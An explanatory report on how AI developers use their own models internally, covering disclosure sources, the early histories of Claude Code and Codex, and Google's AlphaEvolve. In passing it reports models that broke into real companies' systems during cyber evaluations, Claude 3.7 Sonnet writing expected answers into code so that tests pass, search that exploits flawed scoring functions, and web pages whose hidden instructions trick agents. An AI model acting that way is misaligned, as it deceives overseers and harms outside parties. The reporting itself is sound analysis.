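# How frontier AI developers use their own models internally: the public record

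## What is internal model use, and how does the public learn of it?

Internal use, also called internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own AI model for real work inside the company. This work includes writing software, analysing experiments and producing training data for the next model. Outsiders can sometimes use the same model, but staff usually have it first, and some models never reach the public. Anthropic's employees, for example, used versions of Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced the model in April 2026.

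Internal use matters to people outside these companies. Staff, and the models they run, can reach things customers cannot, such as training systems, private code and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also describes internal use as "upstream" of public products. A developer that speeds up its research with its best model changes what everyone else gets later, and when.

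Most of the public evidence concerns six companies. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with limited human direction). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the GPT models behind it and Codex, also a coding agent. Google builds the Gemini models, largely through its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains models for its own services and for outside users. Microsoft owns the code-hosting site GitHub, sells OpenAI's models alongside its own software, and trains some models itself. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok, which is also available on the social network X.

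### What counts as internal use

Researchers disagree about how much the term should cover. Kwon and Casper restrict it to systems available only within the organisation that built them. Meta similarly defines it as covering models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", as quoted in Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025). On that reading, a model stops counting once it is released, even if engineers keep using it as before, which would leave out a lot of internal use. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale, as the model its staff used most.

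*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal use by the task. It counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes its research, training or core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate position, counting unreleased models as well as public ones that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

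The broad sense of internal use works best for describing what companies do. It covers real work inside the company, with either a public model or an unreleased one. Whether the model is publicly available is a separate fact worth stating each time, because an engineer using last month's product is in a rather different position from one using a model no customer has seen.

### From training run to release

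A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's weights until the model responds well. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also describes parallel versions, including a "helpful only" one without safeguards. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often use such versions for research, where a model that complies with every request is more useful.

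A single product name can cover several versions of a model. The Mythos Preview that staff first used was an early checkpoint, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times afterwards, partly because of what employees had seen the early versions do. A statement about the version staff used may therefore not hold for the version the company releases.

Anthropic used to let employees use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. It gave staff several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 for provisional use, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on", according to a passage that Pistillo quotes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review to check whether the model behaved as intended. During the review, only a small testing group had access, and Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. Research leaders read the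 findings before the company opened the model to wider use.

Internal use begins at that opening, or more exactly when an employee first uses the model for a task and intends to keep the result. It does not begin when training ends or when the model launches.

Trusted testers, the next group to get access, are people or organisations that a developer picks to receive a model or tool before general release. Some outside pilot users tried early versions of Mythos Preview. Later, organisations that maintain important software received the model on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. The internal-only period runs from first staff use until anyone outside the developer gets access. For Mythos Preview, it ended before the announcement because the pilot users already had access.

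The last stage is general release. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally, largely because of the model's hacking ability. It then released a later model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners, and described both in a single system card (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers may also use a model internally without planning to release it. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic employees use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions" that it trains and evaluates as part of its standard research. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second alone suggests an experiment. A model that staff rely on every day is in internal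 use, whatever the company plans to do with it later.

### Four activities that accounts often mix

A company interacts with its own model in at least four different ways, and much of the confusion about internal use comes from treating them as the same.

Testing means giving a model tasks in order to learn about the model, such as whether it can find software flaws or whether it lies. The testers have no use for the output afterwards. In ordinary work, an engineer wants the output, such as code, and learns about the model only incidentally. This distinction matters when measuring how long a company used a model internally before release. Delaney and colleagues write that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, but in a footnote they describe the same months as a period of internal use and safety testing. They then offer GPT-5's three weeks as a sign that such periods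 have shortened. According to another footnote, those three weeks are only the time that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5 before release. OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. The paper is therefore comparing OpenAI's whole period of use and testing for GPT-4 with one outside group's testing period for GPT-5.

Staff testing, or dogfooding, falls somewhere between the two. Employees do their normal jobs with an unfinished product, and their complaints become evidence about it. Anthropic included such complaints in its formal assessment of Mythos Preview. It found that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model for real work.

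Using models to build other models is a narrower activity than using them for ordinary work, but a more consequential one. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex "to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases". Unlike a mistake in an expense tool, a mistake in training data or training code can pass into the successor model. Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned or compromised model could cause such damage without anyone noticing.

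Internal use also includes production use, where a model runs as a standing part of the company's systems without a person prompting it. Kwon and Casper cite Musk's statement that Grok would read every post and watch more than 100 million videos a day to match users with content. X's users would see the results, but they would not be using Grok as a customer uses a chatbot. Anthropic's February risk report describes a less visible case, in which staff had deployed Opus 4.6 in security work and in the safeguards around other deployments, "both with and without human operators".

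Headline figures rarely separate these categories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the AI-written share of the company's code at about 90 percent, a figure that Kwon and Casper repeat, but it combines code for customer products with code for training new models.

### What each kind of source can show

Outsiders can learn about a public product without its maker's help, because users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart. They have almost no such evidence about internal use. Employees leak information, accidents sometimes reach outsiders and some laws require reports, so Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the case when they conclude that information comes out "only when companies choose to disclose". But the required reports help regulators more than the public. California and New York require large developers to summarise the risks of their internal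 use, normally every three months, and those summaries are confidential.

Product announcements are the easiest source to find. They give a date, name a model and sometimes mention how staff or early customers used it, but companies write them to sell the product. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic included feedback from customers with early access who had run their own tests. The feedback is good evidence that those customers had the model early, but weak evidence of how well it works, because the company chooses which comments to publish.

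A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Cards usually accompany a release, so developers normally don't publish one for a model they keep internal. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without a general release. Much of what outsiders know about early staff use of models comes from passing remarks in cards, such as Anthropic's statement that it had used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deployment. Cards can change after publication, so a quotation from one needs a date. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low".

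A risk report is a developer's published argument about how risky its models are in use, including its own use of them. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months and covers all its models, even those it runs only internally. The public learned of Model 2 from one of these reports. However, the reports lag behind events and omit some information. The August 2026 report described the situation as of 15 July. In an April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had redacted text that might help people misuse the model or reveal commercially sensitive information, and that some outside reviewers would see the full version.

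A risk report can also rest on less evidence than its length suggests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February finding that its models posed very little risk of automating research. Opus 4.6 scored too close to the top of most of the relevant tests for them to measure anything further, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

Employees who answer a company survey know what they did last week, but they have to guess how long it would have taken without the model. Productivity figures depend on that guess, however large the sample. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. This figure indicates how helpful employees found the model, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the company moved. Staff interviews can show how a particular team divides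 its work with a model and where it still checks every line, which surveys don't capture. They are poor evidence for the company as a whole, particularly when the employer chose who would speak.

Answers to outside questionnaires are scarcer and often more useful, because the company doesn't choose the questions. METR put written and spoken questions to Anthropic when it reviewed one of the company's sabotage risk reports. Members of Congress have also questioned developers by letter. Even a refusal to answer is informative, since it shows that the company has information it prefers not to disclose.

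Leaks reveal more than other sources about what a company would rather not publish. They tend to be incomplete, such as a document without the reply to it or one unnamed employee's view of a dispute. Outsiders can seldom tell how typical this material is, so a leak is much stronger evidence once the company confirms it or a second source matches it.

Incident disclosures, in which a developer reports that something went wrong, are more credible than the praise in launch posts. Companies benefit from praising their products and would write much the same launch post whether the product was excellent or merely good. Admitting a failure drives away customers and invites investigation, so companies have little reason to invent one. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real companies during cybersecurity evaluations. We can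 be about as certain that these break-ins happened as we can be of anything in the public record.

The rest of such a disclosure deserves no special credit, because the company still decides how far to search, which cause to name and which records to show. In a letter of 10 August, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up, the office asked which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Promised remedies need the most caution, because a published rule is no evidence that anyone follows it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out a sensible rule that cyber evaluations should by default run without internet access, and that staff should verify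 this before each one starts.

How far to trust a disclosure therefore depends more on the individual claim than on the type of document. In its August risk report, Anthropic mostly argued that risks were low, but it also admitted the eleven-month lapse covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing a lot that it had no duty to disclose, assuming "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

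## How did staff use Claude Code and Codex before their public launch?

Large software companies were trying out AI coding tools with their own engineers well before Claude Code or Codex existed. Google built one that completed code as engineers typed. In a 2022 post on Google's research blog, Maxim Tabachnyk and Stoyan Nikolov reported on its use by more than 10,000 of the company's developers. The developers accepted between 25 and 34 percent of the suggestions, which made up 3 percent of new code, measured in characters. Developers who saw single-line suggestions spent 6 percent less time between builds and tests than a control group.

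Meta gave its engineers a similar tool, CodeCompose, which ran on a language model further trained on the company's code. A 2023 paper by Vijayaraghavan Murali and colleagues at Meta reported that CodeCompose made 4.5 million suggestions over 15 days. Engineers accepted 22 percent of them, and 8 percent of the code its users wrote came from accepted suggestions. Michael Bolin, a co-author, later worked on Codex at OpenAI. Coding agents are harder to measure than autocomplete, because an engineer either accepts or ignores an autocomplete suggestion, while an agent may spend ten minutes on a task and return a partly correct result. The early figures for Claude Code and Codex are much rougher and come mostly from interviews with the people who built the tools.

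### Claude Code

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and began building small experiments to learn the company's API, which outside programmers use to send requests to Claude. One ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Cherny said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from spring 2025, that the program could at first look up what music he was playing and comment on it, or take a screenshot of his video player and explain what was happening. It became useful once he let it run commands and write code.

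*How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) traces that step to a conversation with Cat Wu, who was studying how AI agents use computers and later became the tool's product manager. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed Cherny, Wu and the project's second engineer, Sid Bidasaria.

Cherny took inspiration from Aider, an open-source coding tool, according to *Insights on Claude Code (from Latent Space Podcast)*, notes on the spring interview by a listener, vladg. The notes also mention an older Anthropic tool called Clyde, which was slow but could write pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone reviews before merging.

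In *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, the transcript of a later interview, Cherny recalled giving the Claude Code prototype to his team about two days after he first got it working. The next day he found Robert, the engineer who sat across from him, already writing code with it, and protested that it was only a prototype.

Staff had an unreleased tool at this point, but probably not an unreleased model. Cherny told Latent Space that he used the same public API as everyone else. Orosz writes that the first prototypes ran on "Claude 3.6", a nickname for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in late October 2024. That would mean Cherny had the model some weeks before customers did, but Orosz's account more likely combines events from different points that autumn. If so, any outside programmer with access to Claude could in principle have built the same tool.

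In November 2024 the team released a version for staff testing. About 20 percent of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day, and 50 percent were using it by the fifth.

Both percentages come from Orosz's interview, published in September 2025, ten months after the event. Orosz doesn't give the number of engineers or define use, so the 50 percent may well include engineers who opened Claude Code only once. The figures also leave out researchers, who had access too. Cherny had already described the same surge to Latent Space, without percentages, saying that a chart of daily users inside the company was "vertical, like, for days". That earlier description makes it less likely that the account became exaggerated as the product succeeded, although both accounts come from Cherny.

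Dario Amodei noticed the chart too. Cherny recalled that at the review before the external launch, Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool. Nothing in Cherny's accounts suggests that he was. Cherny placed the review in "December or November 2024", which may be why some press accounts date the launch to 2024. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* dates the public release to February 2025 in its chronology of coding models. Anthropic released Claude Code then as a research preview and made it generally available in May. The tool was therefore internal-only for about three months, or about five counting from the first prototype.

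Accounts of how staff used Claude Code before its public launch are anecdotal. Wu analysed data with it and charted the results. One engineer, Jeremy, connected a very early version to a Slack feedback channel, where his program read complaints and opened pull requests with proposed fixes. Cherny couldn't remember what share of the problems it fixed, but he said the share was surprisingly high and that the experiment had changed his mind about this way of working.

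The team was still using Claude Code to build Claude Code on the night before the launch. Cherny had tried several published libraries for displaying formatted text in a terminal, but each got some detail of spacing or colour wrong. At about 10 p.m. he asked Claude to write a replacement. Claude produced one after one or two prompts, and Anthropic shipped it.

### Codex

OpenAI has used the name Codex for two different things. The first, from 2021, was a model that completed lines of code, and GitHub's autocomplete tool, Copilot, ran on it. OpenAI then stopped using the name for some time. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Codex Team* that OpenAI revived the name because it suited the new product.

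The 2025 Codex is a coding agent that takes a whole task, works on it for up to half an hour and returns a pull request. Hanson Wang, one of the researchers who trained its first model, codex-1, described the model as o3, a general reasoning model, with additional training for software engineering. It did not come from the 2021 Codex model, so a report of someone using "Codex" in 2022 is not evidence about the agent.

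Claude Code began as one engineer's side project, whereas OpenAI's leaders asked for something like Codex before it existed. *How Codex is built* (Orosz, 2026) reports that OpenAI experimented with several kinds of software agent during 2024. That autumn, it made an "autonomous software engineer" one of its main goals for 2025 because Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, wanted one. The project's first agent ran in a terminal, and Latent Space gives its name as 10X. The first leaks about the work appeared in January 2025, according to Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*.

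Two teams then built different versions. One built Codex CLI, a command-line tool that runs on a programmer's own computer. The other built a web version that runs on a cloud computer that OpenAI provides, so a programmer can hand over a task and do something else.

OpenAI released the Codex command-line tool in April 2025 and the web version, inside ChatGPT, in May. But in OpenAI's recorded conversation *Codex is for Everyone* (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, called the web version the first public one. Latent Space's article from the day of the web launch is the better evidence, because it refers to the command-line tool as a release from the previous month.

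The order of events at OpenAI is harder to establish. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on the launch of Codex's web version, published an account of it in July 2025, after leaving the company. The project took seven weeks from the first line of code to the public launch, according to Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost of Building OpenAI's Next Big Thing*. The launch was in mid-May, so work would have started in late March, two or three weeks before OpenAI released the command-line tool. It is less clear when colleagues outside the team could first use the web version, but they can't have had it for more than a few weeks before the public did.

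Seven weeks is a very short time for such a product, and French-Owen said it was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. KnowTechie, relying on a TechCrunch report, puts the team at about 17 people. But the seven weeks cover only the last part of the work. Orosz writes that people who had worked on OpenAI's earlier prototypes joined the project, and the team could start from o3 instead of training a model from scratch. French-Owen's figure is good evidence of how fast OpenAI can finish a product once it has the model and the people.

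OpenAI staff who tested Codex were testing a new model, codex-1, as well as a new tool. Only OpenAI staff and early testers had codex-1 before the web launch, whereas Claude Code's early users could get its underlying model elsewhere.

Before that launch, the builders used Codex on bugs they had been unable to fix. Wang said that pasting a description of the problem into Codex was sometimes the easiest thing to try, and that the team was surprised by how often it produced a usable fix. At one in the morning before the launch, the team still could not fix a faulty animation and was considering leaving it out. An engineer described the fault to Codex and ran the same request four times, and one of the attempts fixed it.

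OpenAI's guide *How OpenAI uses Codex* describes wider staff use, based on interviews with engineers and internal usage data. It lists security, infrastructure, performance and product teams as daily users. Their tasks included navigating unfamiliar code, speeding up slow code and resolving incidents under tight deadlines. A backend engineer quoted in the guide had Codex replace every use of an outdated function and open the pull request, which took minutes instead of the hours the engineer would have expected. A product engineer used it to find every remaining instance of an old pattern that was holding up a launch.

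OpenAI wrote the guide partly to teach customers how to use a product it sells, so the guide is better evidence of the range of tasks staff gave Codex than of how well Codex did them. It also describes settled daily habits, which are more likely to date from the months after the launch than from the hurried weeks before it.

### How staff testing changed the tools and the models

The main advantage of staff testing is speed. A company can give its employees a version too rough to sell, hear what is wrong with it the same day and replace it. Orosz found that by the summer of 2025 Claude Code's developers were releasing a new internal version with every change, about 60 to 100 a day, and an external one almost every day. Everyone at Anthropic used the internal version. By early 2026 the Codex team had a similar but slower routine, with up to three or four internal releases a day and a public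 one every few days.

Before the launch, Claude Code had only a handful of developers, and little separated the people testing it from those building it. Bidasaria found the tool after joining Anthropic in November 2024, liked it and joined Cherny on the project. Wu sent Cherny so much feedback that he asked for Wu when the team needed a product manager.

One of the bigger design choices, how Claude Code finds the relevant parts of a large body of code, shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. Very early versions used an index that the team prepared in advance. The team compared this with several alternatives and chose to let the model search the files itself, using ordinary programmers' search commands. Cherny told Latent Space that this did better than everything else by a wide margin. When the hosts asked on what benchmark, he answered that it was mostly "vibes", along with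 some internal benchmarks.

A formal test might not have served the team any better at that stage, because everything was changing so quickly. But the impressions that decided the matter came from people at Anthropic, as did the security concern that Cherny gave as another reason. The company would have had to store the index somewhere, and it did not want to upload its very sensitive code to an outside provider. Many customers presumably feel the same about their code. A customer who cared more about cost might have chosen differently, because searching afresh each time is slower and uses the model more.

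Wu said that most of Anthropic's research team used Claude Code day to day, so the people who train Claude saw its failures firsthand and could address them in later training. The example in the interview was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes followed a request so literally that it missed what the user obviously meant. If Cherny told it to get a test to pass, it might write the expected answer into the code without improving the program. Customers already had that model when Cherny and Wu described the fault, so staff use was helping to improve the next model and had not prevented this one's release.

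The known link between staff use and training is looser at OpenAI. Wang said the company's models could beat almost everyone at OpenAI in programming contests and still write code that a professional engineer would not want to merge. The team therefore trained codex-1 on the habits of working engineers, such as describing a change properly and matching the style of the surrounding code. Wang and Embiricos don't say how much of this came from colleagues' complaints.

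The training also needed realistic code, and real code is messy. Embiricos once showed Wang the code of a startup that OpenAI had acquired, as a possible training environment. Wang asked where the unit tests were (the small automatic checks that the agent uses to verify its work), but the code had none.

### Why the companies released them

Staff were enthusiastic about Claude Code, but Orosz reports that Anthropic debated internally whether to release it or keep it for the company's own use. Wu told Latent Space that the team had to invest in the tool because all the researchers were using it, and it was the team's one way to make them really productive. Releasing it could help a rival's researchers in the same way, which would be a reason to keep it internal.

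However, Anthropic had less to protect than this suggests. Cherny described Claude Code as the thinnest possible layer over the model, with nothing very secret in its source code. Anthropic already sold access to the model, so a capable competitor could have built something similar, and OpenAI was working on its own terminal agent. Cherny also said that Anthropic released Claude Code partly to learn how people use agents. Its own engineers' use could not show this, because they are an unusual sample of users.

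The team was also betting that a bare tool could become a big product in a year or so, as the models improved. Cherny said that a company wanting broad appeal at the time would have built a polished code editor instead. Given that plan, the team had little reason to wait until the tool felt finished.

Anthropic had to decide how much freedom an agent should have on users' computers. Claude Code runs directly on the user's machine, where it could delete files it shouldn't. Cherny would have preferred to run everything inside a container, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage, but thought most people wouldn't go to the trouble. The team instead made Claude Code ask the user before it acts, and Orosz calls this permission system the most complex part of the product.

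Anthropic let Claude Code fetch web pages only after Claude Code's launch, having worked with its lawyers on a secure version of the feature. The caution was reasonable, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into writing malicious code. Staff who test a tool mainly on their employer's own files would seldom encounter such instructions.

Embiricos and Wang describe no comparable debate at OpenAI about keeping Codex in-house. The questions they describe were about how much to finish before launch. Embiricos praised the company's willingness to cut features and launch quickly. OpenAI released the two versions of Codex as separate products, which the team planned to combine later. It presented the web version as a research preview, and Embiricos called that version a thought experiment about what coding would be like if the AI worked on its own computer.

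The team was more conservative about review and about its intended audience. A developer had to decide whether the agent's code was good enough to pass on, and colleagues could then review it like any other change. One customer's proposed quotation for the launch announcement recommended Codex to product managers as well as engineers. Embiricos used it for product management too, but the team seems to have left the line out because it was aiming at professional software engineers.

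### Does fast adoption by staff show that a tool is useful?

Half of Anthropic's engineering department took up Claude Code within a week, while it was still unfinished, which is some evidence that the tool worked. Engineers are hard to please, and these had alternatives, since Cherny said that staff also used competing coding tools. When Orosz spoke to the team in 2025, more than 80 percent of the Anthropic engineers who write code were still using Claude Code day to day.

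But these engineers differed from later customers in several ways, most of which raised early adoption. Staff paid nothing, so they only had to decide whether the tools were worth the time it took to try them. Outside users spent about six dollars a day on average in the spring of 2025, while some people at Anthropic ran up costs of thousands of dollars a day with automated work.

Price also affects what counts as success. The animation fix on the eve of the Codex launch took four attempts, only one of which worked, and for an OpenAI engineer that was an excellent result. A customer who pays by usage would also be paying for the three failures and for someone's time to find the attempt that worked.

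Staff also worked close to the people building the tools. Robert could lean across the desk and ask Cherny what had gone wrong, and a colleague with a good idea could join the project. At OpenAI, the builders also adapted their code to suit the agent. Embiricos explained that the team chose the project's code name, WHAM, after checking how often the word already appeared in the company's code, so that Codex could easily search for the project's code. Most customers start with whatever names and tests their code already has, and some resemble the startup with no tests.

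Skill at instructing models probably mattered most. Cherny and his colleagues watched people of varying experience use Claude Code and found that those who were good at instructing models did very well with it, even if they weren't programmers, while for others it tended to go wrong. Anthropic's staff work with Claude for a living, and engineers at an AI company have a professional reason to try a new agent even when it isn't yet much help.

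OpenAI ran into this difference before launching Codex. The team gave an early version to a group of testers, apparently outsiders, and told them to use it however they wanted. Many of them did not find it very useful. The team then looked at how people inside OpenAI used the same kind of tool and found that they gave the agent many tasks at once, sometimes the same task several times, and kept whatever worked. It changed how it introduced new users to Codex so that they would work this way too.

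This is the most informative episode in either product's history because it comes close to comparing insiders and outsiders on the same product. The only source is Embiricos's recollection, which includes no numbers, but he had little reason to invent a story in which many testers were unimpressed with his product.

The outsiders who liked Codex from the start seem to have been those most like OpenAI's own staff. Every's *Vibe Check Codex OpenAI's New Coding Agent*, a review based on a few days of testing before the launch, called it useful, a little rough, and clearly meant for senior engineers. Sottiaux later gave a harsher verdict, saying that many developers found it too much trouble to recreate their working setup on OpenAI's computers, and that the models weren't yet reliable enough for long tasks. OpenAI's engineers had evidently been willing to tolerate much more than customers were.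 OpenAI then put more of its effort into the version that runs on the user's own machine.

Cherny later described the early Claude Code in fairly modest terms. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write terminal commands correctly and had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time. There had been early signs, he wrote, that it "may become broadly useful for coding one day". He was describing late 2024, about when half of Anthropic's engineers took up the tool and Amodei asked about the chart. Cherny was making a point about progress and may have understated how well the tool worked at first. In the spring of 2025 he had guessed that Claude Code doubled his own productivity, but that the gain was perhaps 10 percent for colleagues who used it only for small things, such as describing their changes. The chart of daily users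 did not distinguish between these two groups.

Paying developers turned out to share the engineers' enthusiasm. Orosz reported that use of Claude Code grew more than tenfold in the three months after its general release in May 2025, by which time its annualized revenue exceeded $500 million. However, Anthropic also released Claude 4 that May, so these customers were using a better model than the one staff had tried in November.

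## What did Google do with AlphaEvolve before announcing it?

By the time Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, Google's data centres had been using a scheduling rule found by an early version of it for more than a year. AlphaEvolve takes a working program and searches for a better one, which is a narrower use than that of Claude Code and Codex, which help engineers with whatever task comes up.

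AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 system that could improve a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from a language model, and each had to be quick to test. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that accompanied the announcement, that the newer system can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs only thousands of suggestions, and a single test can run for hours. Those changes made the method practical for the large, slow-to-test software that Google runs in production.

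### How the search works

A person gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and a scoring function, and marks which parts of the program AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. The scoring function is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

AlphaEvolve then runs a loop. It picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt with some earlier programs and their scores. A language model replies with an edit, written as lines to find and lines to replace them with. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the scoring function on the new program and stores the result. The version in the white paper used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.

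Suppose an engineer wants a rule for choosing which machine gets each computing job, and scores each rule by how many of 1,000 simulated jobs it places. The engineer's own rule places 800. In the first round, the models propose three edits. One sends each job to the machine with the most free memory, and places 780. Another chooses the machine with the least spare processing power that can still take the job, and places 840. The third crashes, so it gets no score.

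In the second round, AlphaEvolve prompts its models to improve the program that placed 840 jobs and includes the one that placed 780 as inspiration. One model combines the two ideas into a rule based on both processing power and memory, which places 880 jobs. Another edit places only 830. The program that placed 880 is now the best, and later prompts will often start from it.

The 780 program did worse than the engineer's original, but it supplied half of the winning idea. A search that kept only the best program would have discarded it. AlphaEvolve's database is therefore based partly on two older techniques. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each of several types, and the other technique divides programs into "islands" that develop mostly separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of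 the properties used to keep the collection varied.

Nobody has to check each suggestion, because a bad one gets a low score. But if the scoring function has a flaw, the search will reward programs that exploit it just as readily as programs that are really better. Writing a good scoring function can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led it to valid solutions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. Both are probably right, since only some problems come with an obvious score.

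### What Google used it for

The scheduling rule belongs to Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processing power is idle, so the idle part is stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to rank the machines that could take a job. In the rule it found, *c* is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and *m* is the share of its free memory:

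score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, although it also weighs other objectives. The sum of the last two terms is 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and grows as they move apart, so the rule favours machines where the job would take similar shares of the free cores and memory. For a job that needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 16 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5, because the job needs a quarter of each. A machine with 8 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. Placing the job there would leave 4 cores and 72 gigabytes free, and much of that memory might then go unused.

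Google reported that the rule, a function of a few lines, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It did not say how many machines or how much money that represents. VentureBeat put the savings in the millions in the headline of *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, but the article gives no figure to support this.

Google's second use of AlphaEvolve was to speed up Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program written to run fast on a particular kind of chip. One important Gemini kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size and timed each candidate on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training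 time by 1 percent. Those two figures are consistent if the kernel had been taking up roughly 4 to 5 percent of training time.

Google's two documents give different figures for how much engineering time this saved. The announcement says the time needed fell from weeks to days, and the white paper says it fell from several months to days. Neither makes clear whether the days include writing the scoring function.

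AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the step in which a model relates different parts of its input to one another. It edited code that a compiler had already optimised, for a model that Google was running at scale on GPUs. The white paper reports a 32 percent speed-up for the attention kernel and 15 percent for the code around it, while the announcement gives "up to" 32.5 percent for the kernel. This made a finished model faster to run, but had no reported effect on training.

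The last use was a change to an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the circuit's description in Verilog, the language that chip designers use, to remove some unnecessary bits. The white paper reports, though the announcement does not, that tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. The finished chip might therefore have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Google gave no figure for the space or power saved.

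### What had run for "over a year"?

The announcement uses "over a year" only for the scheduling rule, which means Google had put the rule into production by May 2024 at the latest. VentureBeat instead wrote that AlphaEvolve itself had been in use inside Google for over a year.

The evidence shows that Google used the rule continuously for a year, but not that it used AlphaEvolve continuously for that long, because a rule can stay in production without anyone running the tool that found it. VentureBeat was still partly right, since some form of AlphaEvolve must be at least as old as the rule. Novikov and colleagues credit the rule to "an early version" and don't say which model it used. Google released its first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024, so the early version almost certainly ran on an older model than the system in the white paper did.

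Google gave vaguer dates for the other three improvements. It said that it had deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across its data centres, hardware and software "over the past year". According to the white paper, the tiling rule was in production and the circuit change was going into an upcoming chip. The paper doesn't say that the faster attention code was in use, so only two of the four improvements were clearly running when Google announced them.

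### What review did Google disclose?

Google described tests of the scheduling rule more than human review of it. AlphaEvolve scored candidates in a simulator built from past records of Google's data centres. Engineers then tried the chosen rule on recent workloads that hadn't been used in the search, rolled it out everywhere and measured the effect, which matched the simulator's results. As a safeguard, Borg first checks which machines can run a job and uses the rule only to rank those, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

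Google tested the tiling rule in a similar way. It collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of the shapes in the search and kept the other half for testing. A poor tile size would slow the multiplication without changing the mathematical operation, so Google regarded the kernel as correct by construction.

The other two changes could have produced wrong answers, and Google was more explicit about human checks on them. TPU designers validated the circuit, and the white paper names four people who verified it. For the attention code, an automatic test compared each edit with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

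Google did not say who approved each change or whether it deployed the scheduling rule in stages. The white paper thanks several people for "reviewing this work" on scheduling and on the kernel, but that could refer to the engineering or to the write-up. Google also did not say how many of AlphaEvolve's proposals its engineers had rejected, or how much computing power the searches used.

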